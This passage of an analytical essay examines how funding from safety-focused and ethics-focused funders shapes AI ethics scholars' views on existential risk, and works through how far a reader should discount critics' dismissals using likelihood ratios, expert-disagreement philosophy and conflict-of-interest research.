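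Government institutes have made similar offers. In October 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute began offering grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, and its examples of the dangers to society included deepfakes and misinformation. Scholars who study either subject could apply with little change to their work. The institute's later and larger fund, the Alignment Project, pays for research on keeping AI systems under control, which far fewer of these scholars are trained to do.

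### What governments stopped supporting

When the British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always" had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere.

The institute's founding remit contradicts the "always". Rishi Sunak, who set it up as prime minister in 2023, said it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle may still have been right about its daily work, since the staff may not have worked on everything in the remit. In that case, scholars of bias lost little money, but they did lose an official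 statement that their subject was part of AI safety.

Ministers kept some present harms among their concerns. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), addressed to the science committee's chair, Kyle listed fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the institute formed a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The change therefore left a scholar who studies fake sexual images better placed than one who studies biased welfare software, because although both harms are happening now, the first scholar can describe the harm as a crime.

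The American changes went further. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation said it had ended grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Research on biased software often concerns race or sex, so some of it could be classed as diversity research. In June the Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

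In July, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST, the government's standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that organisations use to assess their systems. The plan did not mention removing "fairness", but Wired had reported in March that NIST had dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from research partners, along with "responsible AI" and "AI safety". An American scholar who had just replaced "fairness" with "safety" in a proposal would therefore have gained nothing from NIST.

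Cuts like these can push scholars either way, depending largely on their skills. A computer scientist who measures how often face recognition fails on people with dark skin can describe that work as research on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unfamiliar inputs. She can then apply to AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation. A sociologist who interviews people whose benefits an algorithm has stopped can't easily do that, so she is more likely to turn to foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which prefer to fund work on present harms.

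The computer scientist will now write for reviewers who worry about controlling AI, while the sociologist will come to depend on a smaller group of donors who mostly don't, even if neither woman changes her mind about extinction. If many scholars respond this way, the technical half of AI ethics will move toward safety and the social-science half away from it. Comparing the funding acknowledgements in FAccT papers from before and after 2025 could show whether such a split has occurred.

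### Panels, posts and shared venues

Governments that worry about catastrophe appoint experts to advise them, which gives those experts influence that few academic papers have. Critics don't always have to accept the risk to get these roles. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher who fears that AI could cause human extinction, led the first International AI Safety Report for a group of governments. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report despite his scepticism, as was the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. The report, published in January 2025, covers bias, privacy and jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

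Narayanan's appointment is good evidence that a scholar could reject the usual case for existential risk and still be heard, but weaker evidence about people who refuse to discuss the subject. An organiser who needs a sceptic for a panel will probably choose one who argues about evidence over one who calls the other members grifters. This gives critics an incentive to engage with the subject, and their engagement is easily mistaken for agreement.

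A job at an AI company is a stronger incentive, because it brings a salary and often access to unreleased models. Google DeepMind employs social scientists and philosophers to study the effects of its systems, and some of their best-known work has "safety" in the title. People in these jobs have an incentive to treat the company's models as powerful enough to need careful study but manageable enough to sell. Those who think the models are worthless will find the work dull, and those who expect the models to kill everyone may not want to help release them.

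The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI gives scholars another reason to address both ethics and safety. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI in the city. Reviewers in either field might find a paper that connects bias with loss of control out of place, but it has a natural audience at such a meeting.

Sharing a venue can also change very little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that if one group works on fairness and the other on control, they may never discuss how the two interact. They add that one side may borrow the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods or priorities. An ethics scholar could do this by putting "safety" in a title, and a laboratory could do it by putting "ethics" in a mission statement.

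### Ethics methods under a safety heading

The sociotechnical approach is the most developed way to bring AI ethics under the heading of safety. It counts the people and institutions that use an AI system as part of that system. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a version with three layers of testing, covering what a model can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

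Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice. Engineers can test how often the advice is wrong, but researchers have to watch patients use the chatbot to learn whether they believe it, and study clinics to learn whether the chatbot overloads them with worried people. AI ethics scholars have done the last two kinds of research for years. Assessing catastrophic risk takes all three kinds. A model that can describe how to make a pathogen is much more dangerous if an untrained person can follow the description and if the companies that sell the materials don't check their customers.

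The approach predates most of the money now available for it. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who study accountability and system safety, used real cases to argue that engineers could not solve a well-known list of technical safety problems without considering the people around the machine. In 2023 Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that technologists alone should not decide which risks count. Their argument is substantive, but it is also boundary work, because it gives sociologists and philosophers a place in a field that engineers had defined.

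None of this requires a belief that catastrophe is likely. *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* (Tang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, applied fairness research to alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Alignment is a central concern of people who fear losing control of AI, but every commercial chatbot now goes through some version of it. Researchers can study whether that training treats groups unequally without taking a view on extinction. Several of the organisers had earlier run workshops on fairness and privacy, and on fairness and time, so their choice of alignment may reflect little more than what the field was working on in 2026.

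What a scholar does differently can help show whether she has changed her beliefs or only relabelled her work. If she has only relabelled it, she will study the same systems with the same methods and put a new word in the abstract. A scholar who has come to fear catastrophe will usually explain how it might happen, and may drop a project to work on it. If a scholar mentions loss of control in proposals to safety funders but never at FAccT, where it might count against her, she is probably using the term to appeal to the funders.

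Relabelling work as safety research can be honest even when the work itself doesn't change. An audit that catches a dangerous fault is safety research in the ordinary sense, whatever its author thinks about superintelligence. But it would be a mistake to count that author as another expert who believes in existential risk because of the label.

### Scholars who take both kinds of risk seriously

Some scholars take catastrophic risk seriously because they think present harms contribute to it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made this argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which they presented at the AI ethics conference AIES. Shiri Dori-Hacohen runs a laboratory that studies threats to the information people rely on. The two call research on present harms long overdue but complain that it rarely considers how current AI could threaten humanity's existence.

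They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That includes a dictatorship nobody can ever overthrow as well as extinction. They then borrow Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes such a disaster more likely without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation by itself but could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

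Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already produces factors that increase existential risk. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may skip precautions and stop cooperating. Technology companies have grown strong enough to resist states, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted news in Australia during a dispute over a proposed law. They also argue that AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, citing reports by the AI Now Institute. They thus use AI Now's evidence of present harms as evidence about existential risk, without assuming that machines will ever match human intelligence.

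Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue persuasively that their pathways increase the risk, but they don't estimate by how much. If the chance of a nuclear war in some decade were 1%, and false reports from AI systems raised it by a tenth, the added risk would be one in a thousand. That would be well worth preventing, but without an estimate it is hard to compare their pathways with the danger of a model that escapes control. Nearly any social problem can count as a risk factor, since poverty and bad schools also make societies worse at handling a crisis.

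Critics can accept this argument while changing very little of their position. Gebru's warning about military AI is much the same idea, and she hasn't retracted anything she said about machine gods. A scholar who tells a safety funder that surveillance raises existential risk may be sincere and still think a machine takeover is absurd.

In a paper first posted in January 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguished decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones and treated both as possible. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable AI overwhelms humanity. In an accumulative one, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken societies until a shock causes a collapse they can't recover from. Kasirzadeh wants the two fields to work together because they already share problems, and she and Gyevnár expect that cooperation to bring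 the communities closer, even while their values remain different.

Both of them have a stake in this, because they were two of the three judges on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness panel in 2025, which gave them influence over a safety funder's money when they published their case for bridging the following March. The dates suggest that the fund selected people who already held this view, at least in the case of Kasirzadeh, whose paper on accumulative risk came out more than a year before that round. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022, before the fairness track existed, though Benjamin Bucknall was then an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject.

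How much colleagues penalize such scholars is much less clear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an animosity that confuses and alienates newcomers, but they name nobody whose career suffered from it. The penalties may be mostly missed invitations and collaborations, which would leave few traces. They don't seem prohibitive, since an AI ethics conference accepted Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper.

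### The charge of capture

Many critics would regard all these rewards as capture, in which a funder gradually takes over a field's agenda without changing anyone's findings. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that organisations trying to build general AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability. On this view, an ethics scholar who accepts the "safety" label lends them credibility and gets a small grant in return. Varela raises a similar worry about nonprofits in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, asking whether AI companies' offers of free services and staff are too good to be true.

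The renaming of the British institute is the best evidence for the critics. Between 2023 and 2025, scholars of bias could reasonably believe that "AI safety" officially included their subject. Then ministers removed it with a press release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". By being accommodating, these scholars had gained a place under the heading but no control over what it covered. But ministers made that decision without safety funders asking for it.

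The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants offer mixed evidence. Most of the fairness panel's money went to groups that already worked on safety or advanced AI, as the critics would expect. But Wang's grant is for general support, so the laboratory can choose its own questions.

The fund considers what its grantees say in public. According to Manifund, the fund's organisers don't want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation to an AI safety researcher over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The dispute was within the safety community, and nothing suggests that the researcher had denied existential risk, but it shows that a safety funder can withhold promised money because of what someone says. The rule on inflaming discourse could well apply to a critic who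 calls safety researchers grifters, and a scholar who hopes for a grant may start to choose milder words before anyone asks.

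## Deciding how far to discount a dismissal

A critic's incentives affect how far to trust their word, but not whether their arguments are sound. A reader can therefore examine the arguments first. For claims the critic makes without argument, the reader can then ask how likely the critic was to make them even if the risk were real.

### Arguments before motives

The reader needs to know which danger the critic is dismissing. Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to extinction. People might cause it by accident or misuse, for example by using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Misuse doesn't require a machine as clever as a person. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who easily got a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. So the argument that chatbots understand nothing gives hardly any reason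 to doubt the danger from misuse.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophical paper on how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which an outsider can check, and esoteric ones, which only a specialist can check. Richards and colleagues' statement that people still run the power stations is exoteric. The claim that a program trained on text can never learn to plan is esoteric, so a reader who accepts it is taking the critic's word for it. A discount for incentives should apply only to the esoteric premises and to the step from premises to conclusion, which Goldman thinks outsiders also judge badly.

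Outsiders can eventually check some claims that only specialists can judge at first. Goldman's example is an eclipse in 2130, which only a specialist can predict now but anyone will be able to see when it happens. He thinks a record of past predictions may be the best evidence an outsider can get about an expert. Predictions about AI often become checkable within a year or two. Someone who said that language models were about to stop improving should lose authority on capability, whoever funds them, and so should someone who predicted a disaster by a date that has passed without one.

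If a reader can't follow the argument at all, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent answers none, probably knows more, although a polished debater can give the same impression. Readers can seldom make this comparison with critics of existential risk because, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, the sceptical case has appeared mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that a layperson who rates the experts will reliably reach a better justified judgement. This doubt is a good reason to treat the results of the tests below as rough, and sometimes to stay undecided.

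### Four tests of an incentive

Showing that an incentive explains a critic's view requires a comparison with other times, other people or other statements.

| Test | Evidence against the incentive as the explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the view come before the money? | The scholar stated it years before the grant | The scholar first stated it after the grant |
| Did it change when the money changed? | The funder changed and the view did not | The view changed soon after the funder did |
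| Do people with other funders hold it? | It is just as common among them | It is rare among them |
| Has the speaker said things that cost them? | Yes, on the same question | Everything they say suits the funder |

If a scholar dismissed existential risk before receiving funding, the timing rules out only the money that came later as an influence. A doctoral student with no grant to protect still has supervisors to please and a job to find, and a grant she wins later can discourage her from reconsidering. A dismissal that follows funding doesn't prove much either, because people often form a view on a subject only after somebody pays them to study it. Readers may also get the order wrong if they don't know about earlier payments. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found that only 2% of the economists they surveyed thought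 their profession disclosed its conflicts of interest properly.

When a scholar's view and funder change together, the view may have changed first. A researcher might leave a company because she has come to think it reckless. Something else that year, such as the release of a much better model, may also have changed her view. If her view stayed the same when her funder changed, that is weak evidence that funding had no influence when neither funder cared about the view. Rewards can also arrive long after the statement that earned them. Barrios and colleagues told people about a paper that found chief executives were underpaid. Trust in the finding fell by 42% when people learned that the author was seeking a seat on a company board, and by 30% when they learned that the author got one two years later.

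A few people are sceptical without foundation money, but that doesn't show that the money has no effect, just as lung cancer in non-smokers doesn't show that smoking is harmless. To find out whether the money makes scepticism more common, a researcher would have to compare the proportion of scholars who dismiss the risk among those with the money and those without it. Sceptics without the money may also have incentives of their own, as the investor David Sacks does when he accuses Anthropic of hype.

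The most informative result is a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, but it has to do so on the question at issue. A critic who has quarrelled with Google over bias has shown courage, which makes her a more credible witness in general, but she may still be unwilling to admit to a danger her colleagues deny. The statement also has to go against her interests on balance, since one that loses one audience may win a larger one. Barrios and colleagues tested how people react when an author goes against their own record. They described a paper on taxes and growth, then revealed that its author had written a book in favour of higher taxes. Economists trusted the paper 4% more if it contradicted the book and 5% less if it agreed. The general public trusted it 19% less in both cases, which is a mistake when the paper contradicts the book, because an author has little reason to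 invent evidence against their own book.

### Sponsorship and conclusions in other fields

Medical researchers have studied how funding affects conclusions far more than anyone else. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

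The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (concealing treatment assignments from participants or researchers), so checking the methods would not have exposed the bias. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so someone who read the data instead of the summary would have avoided some of the bias. A critic's paper can likewise be carefully argued and still have a slanted conclusion or omit a danger such as misuse.

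The difference can be much larger. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (2016) examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry favoured the drinks, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. With only four reviews in the first group, the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

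Part of the gap in medicine may come from selection. A company will presumably pay for a large trial only if a drug looks promising, so sponsored trials should succeed more often even if everyone is honest. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, as did 80% of those with mixed funding. Those figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from bias rather than selection.

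Foundations have no drug to sell, so economics offers closer parallels. Barrios and colleagues cite one study which found that government-funded research reports larger benefits from government spending, and another which found that central banks' papers report larger benefits from the banks' own bond-buying. Neither governments nor central banks were trying to make a profit. A foundation that has chosen to fund work on bias might like to hear that bias matters a great deal, and that preference would reward scholars more for the priority claim than for the capability claim.

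The size of a payment made little difference to the people Barrios and colleagues surveyed. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced their trust in a finding by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. The researchers conclude that bias comes more from motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely find the convenient answer more convincing, than from selling results. Control over publication mattered more than money, since trust fell by 52% when a company that had supplied data could review the paper before publication, and rose by 12% when the company had waived that right. These figures measure readers' suspicions rather than actual bias, but they are a reason to ask first whether a funder can stop a critic from publishing, and then how much it gave.

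### Putting numbers on the discount

The following numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often critics dismiss strong claims about risk or weak ones.

Suppose a reader thinks a particular claim, such as that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, is equally likely to be weak or strong. Suppose also that an unbiased critic dismisses weak claims 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. A dismissal is then four times as likely if the claim is weak, so the likelihood ratio is 4. After a dismissal, the reader multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio and gets 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the claim is weak.

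Now suppose that 50 out of 100 critics would dismiss the claim whatever the evidence. If the claim is weak, 40 of the other 50 also dismiss it, for a total of 90. If it is strong, only 10 of them do, for a total of 60. A dismissal is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is weak, and it raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is weak from 50% to only 60%.

A concession from the same group of critics needs no discount. Only the 50 unbiased critics ever concede, and 40 of them do so if the claim is strong, compared with 10 if it is weak. The ratio is still 4, this time in favour of the risk.

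But some critics may also gain by conceding, for instance if they hope for a grant from a safety funder. The table shows the effect of assuming that some would concede regardless of the evidence.

| Would dismiss regardless | Would concede regardless | Ratio for a dismissal | Chance the claim is weak after a dismissal | Ratio for a concession | Chance the claim is strong after a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
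| 0% | 0% | 4 | 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 60% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.4 | 59% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.9 | 65% | 1.9 | 65% |

Even a few critics with an incentive to concede can make concessions much weaker evidence. In the third row, 18 critics in 100 concede a weak claim, and 10 of those 18 would have conceded however weak the claim was. Funding for AI safety has grown so fast that a concession made in 2026 probably deserves less weight than the same concession did in 2016.

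The assumption that half of critics would dismiss any claim may be too high. We can compare it roughly with the Cochrane figures on drug studies. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, 67% of sponsored ones would, which is what we'd expect if about a third of sponsored studies would favour it regardless. If 60% of independent studies favoured it, the share of sponsored studies that would favour it regardless would be about half. So half is near the top of what these figures suggest for companies testing their own products, and critics' incentives to dismiss catastrophic risk are usually less direct. If a third of critics would dismiss the risk regardless, a dismissal moves the reader to 65% instead of 60%.

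The reader's prior belief often matters more. Someone who has read the arguments and sees only a 20% chance that the claim is weak would move to 50% after an unbiased critic's dismissal and to 27% after a dismissal from the group in which half are biased. Neither dismissal should convince this reader that the claim is probably weak.

### When ten critics are not ten witnesses

If ten critics were independent and each dismissal had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the claim being weak, the ratios would multiply to about 58, and a reader who began at even odds would be 98% sure the claim was weak. Ten critics who share funders, conferences and friends provide much less evidence than that.

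A second critic's agreement with a first counts as further evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing more from theirs. The same can be true without complete obedience. Suppose the second critic agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the claim is weak or strong. Her likelihood ratio, given what the first critic said, is 80 to 80, or 1, so her agreement adds nothing. The ratio would also be 1 if she agreed 40% of the time in both cases.

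A shared incentive can make a large group less informative than one person. Suppose there is an even chance that funders and reviewers have made dismissal compulsory within a circle of ten critics, so that all ten dismiss the claim. Otherwise, all ten judge it separately and without bias. Ten unbiased critics would all dismiss a weak claim only about 11% of the time and would almost never all dismiss a strong one. Unanimous dismissal therefore has a probability of about 55% if the claim is weak and 50% if it is strong. That ratio of 1.1 raises a reader's probability that the claim is weak from 50% to 53%, a smaller change than one dismissal with a ratio of 1.5 would produce. Ten people judging for themselves would probably have disagreed, so complete agreement makes pressure more likely.

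AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society all depend on the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and scholars in the field often review one another's papers, so their dismissals of existential risk are not fully independent. But these scholars don't agree completely, and nobody requires them to dismiss the risk. Three dismissals from people at these institutes are therefore stronger evidence than one but weaker evidence than three independent ones.

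The reasons scholars give can help show how independent their opinions are. Goldman says an opinion adds evidence if its holder reached it by a separate route, or heard a colleague's reasons and looked hard for flaws before agreeing. He therefore thinks a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group that is less reliable and independent. Bender argues from the nature of language, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue from how slowly institutions adopt technology. If Bender were wrong about language, the argument about institutions could still hold, so these scholars together provide more evidence than two who both cite the stochastic parrots paper.

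In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions adopted from someone else are always worthless as evidence. One reason to agree with him is that followers may have chosen well whom to follow. If fifty capable young scholars could have followed anyone and chose Bender, their choice is some evidence that she is reliable, though weaker evidence if following her was also their best route to a job.

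A second expert with the opposite bias can be more useful than one with the same bias. In *A model of expertise* (2001), an economic model of experts who may hold back what they know, a decision maker never gains by consulting both experts if they are biased in the same direction, and always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. When the model lets experts rebut each other, an extended debate reveals everything they know under some conditions. Real experts also make honest mistakes, which a second expert from the same camp can catch. But a reader who has heard two critics funded by the same foundation should probably look next for a well-informed safety researcher.

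### Three records

The tests yield clearer results for Gebru than for the AI Now Institute or Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who takes both present harms and catastrophic risk seriously.

| Test | Gebru | AI Now | Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| View before the money? | Yes, by 2016 | Unknown for the institute | Yes for her role at a safety fund in 2025; unknown for earlier income |
| Change with the money? | Little on machine takeover, more on companies | Unknown | No known change |
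| Same view with other funders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costly statements? | Yes, but about Google and its products | Gave up company donations | None documented |

Gebru dismissed machine takeover in a 2016 Facebook post, before Microsoft, Google or DAIR had paid her. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) quotes another part of the post, in which she complains about "the current hype", so an early form of her hype claim also dates from 2016.

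After she left Google, she spent much more time on the subject. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, she and her co-authors objected to its focus on "hypothetical risks" in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They also described longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, as a dangerous ideology. According to Time, one of DAIR's two main lines of work was research into the beliefs of people trying to build general AI. An institute with that programme has some stake in those beliefs being wrong, a stake that the student who wrote the Facebook post did not have.

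Gebru has certainly suffered for speaking out. Shortly before Google forced her out, she wrote in an email quoted by Metz that life gets worse "when you start advocating for underrepresented people". She told Fortune (2022) that she knew many large technology companies would blacklist her. But these harms came from criticising Google's hiring and products, and nobody is known to have punished her for dismissing machine takeover. The DAIR statement endorsed some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for artificial media, but this required no concession because her own 2021 paper had proposed the same measures.

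Gebru's record therefore fits sincere conviction better than a financial motive. But the ratio for her testimony depends on whether she would say something different if the risk were real, and things other than money can keep people from changing their minds. If she had good reasons in 2016 that still hold, she can state them and readers can check them. Even if money didn't influence it, a conclusion from 2016 is weak testimony about the models of 2026.

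The AI Now Institute has refused company money since mid-2022. The following spring, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said that the pause letter's focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*. It is unknown whether the institute held this view when companies were among its donors. Kate Crawford, one of its founders, called fears of superintelligence a distraction in The New York Times in 2016. She worked at Microsoft at the time but was writing for herself.

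Even a clear change after 2022 would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT came out within months of the new funding rule and increased talk of catastrophe generally. People with very different employers also made similar arguments in those years. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then at Meta, as saying that current problems deserve full attention, and they mention Frederike Kaltheuner, who took much the same position in 2023 while at Human Rights Watch. Kaltheuner now advises the AI Now Institute, a small example of selection. Giving up company donations probably cost the institute money. That is evidence of its independence from companies, but it doesn't show what the institute would say if it came to fear extinction.

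Kasirzadeh's paper on gradual catastrophes came out before she judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so that role didn't produce her view. But safety funders like to hear an AI ethics scholar grant that catastrophe is possible, and there is no record of the concession harming her, so her mixed view doesn't prove that she is neutral. If the same concession from a critic with nothing to gain would get the full ratio of 4, hers should get a lower one, perhaps the 2.3 in the third row of the earlier table.

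### Four ways to get the discount wrong

A scholar's funding does not prove that their dismissal is wrong. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, learning about a conflict of interest reduced trust in a finding by 28% on average, but people did not conclude that the finding was false. In the calculation above, even if every critic would dismiss the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio would fall only to 1 and the reader would stay at 50%.

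Suppose a critic dismisses a claim, a safety researcher endorses it, and half of each group would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was strong. After discounting, both statements have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so they cancel and a reader who started at 50% stays there. A reader who discounts only the critic weighs 1.5 against the researcher's undiscounted 4 and ends up 73% sure that the claim is strong, without any new evidence.

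Specialists are prone to this mistake. Barrios and colleagues found that economists who study competition were more forgiving than financial economists of a paid expert witness writing about a merger, and less forgiving of a financial consultant writing about trading. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are subject to much the same mental biases as everyone else, so training won't protect either camp.

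Critics already ask about the other side's money. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, told Reuters that the pause letter promoted a story that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Major donors to FLI, the Future of Life Institute, include Musk's foundation. Gebru told Satyanarayana that research in her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy". Both complaints are reasonable, and they imply that readers should also ask which views Ford and MacArthur would prefer.

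Even a sincere dismissal can be uninformative if a television producer chose the scholar because she wanted a debunker. Among 100 unbiased scholars, about 80 would dismiss a claim if it were weak and 20 if it were strong. She will find a guest either way, so viewers are about equally likely to hear a dismissal whether the claim is weak or strong (a likelihood ratio of about 1). They would learn much more from a scholar chosen by someone who didn't know the scholar's opinion. Foundations that pick grantees for their views create the same problem.

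Suppose a reader has already assumed that half of critics would dismiss any argument for existential risk, partly because foundations fund them. Learning that Ford funds a particular critic should not lead the reader to discount that critic's dismissal further, because the assumption already accounts for such grants. Only a tie that is unusual among critics, such as a funder's right to approve findings, justifies a further discount.

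Barrios and colleagues had to allow for the same overlap. Their survey respondents expected some authors to have conflicts, so they already trusted every paper slightly less before learning which had one. The 28% fall in trust was therefore smaller than the full gap between a paper with a conflict and one without. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, the full discount is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). The researchers estimated that 39% of papers in a leading economics journal had potential conflicts, which makes the full discount 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), also about 39%. A reader who started from complete trust should apply the full 39% discount, while one who was already wary should apply only the remaining 28%.
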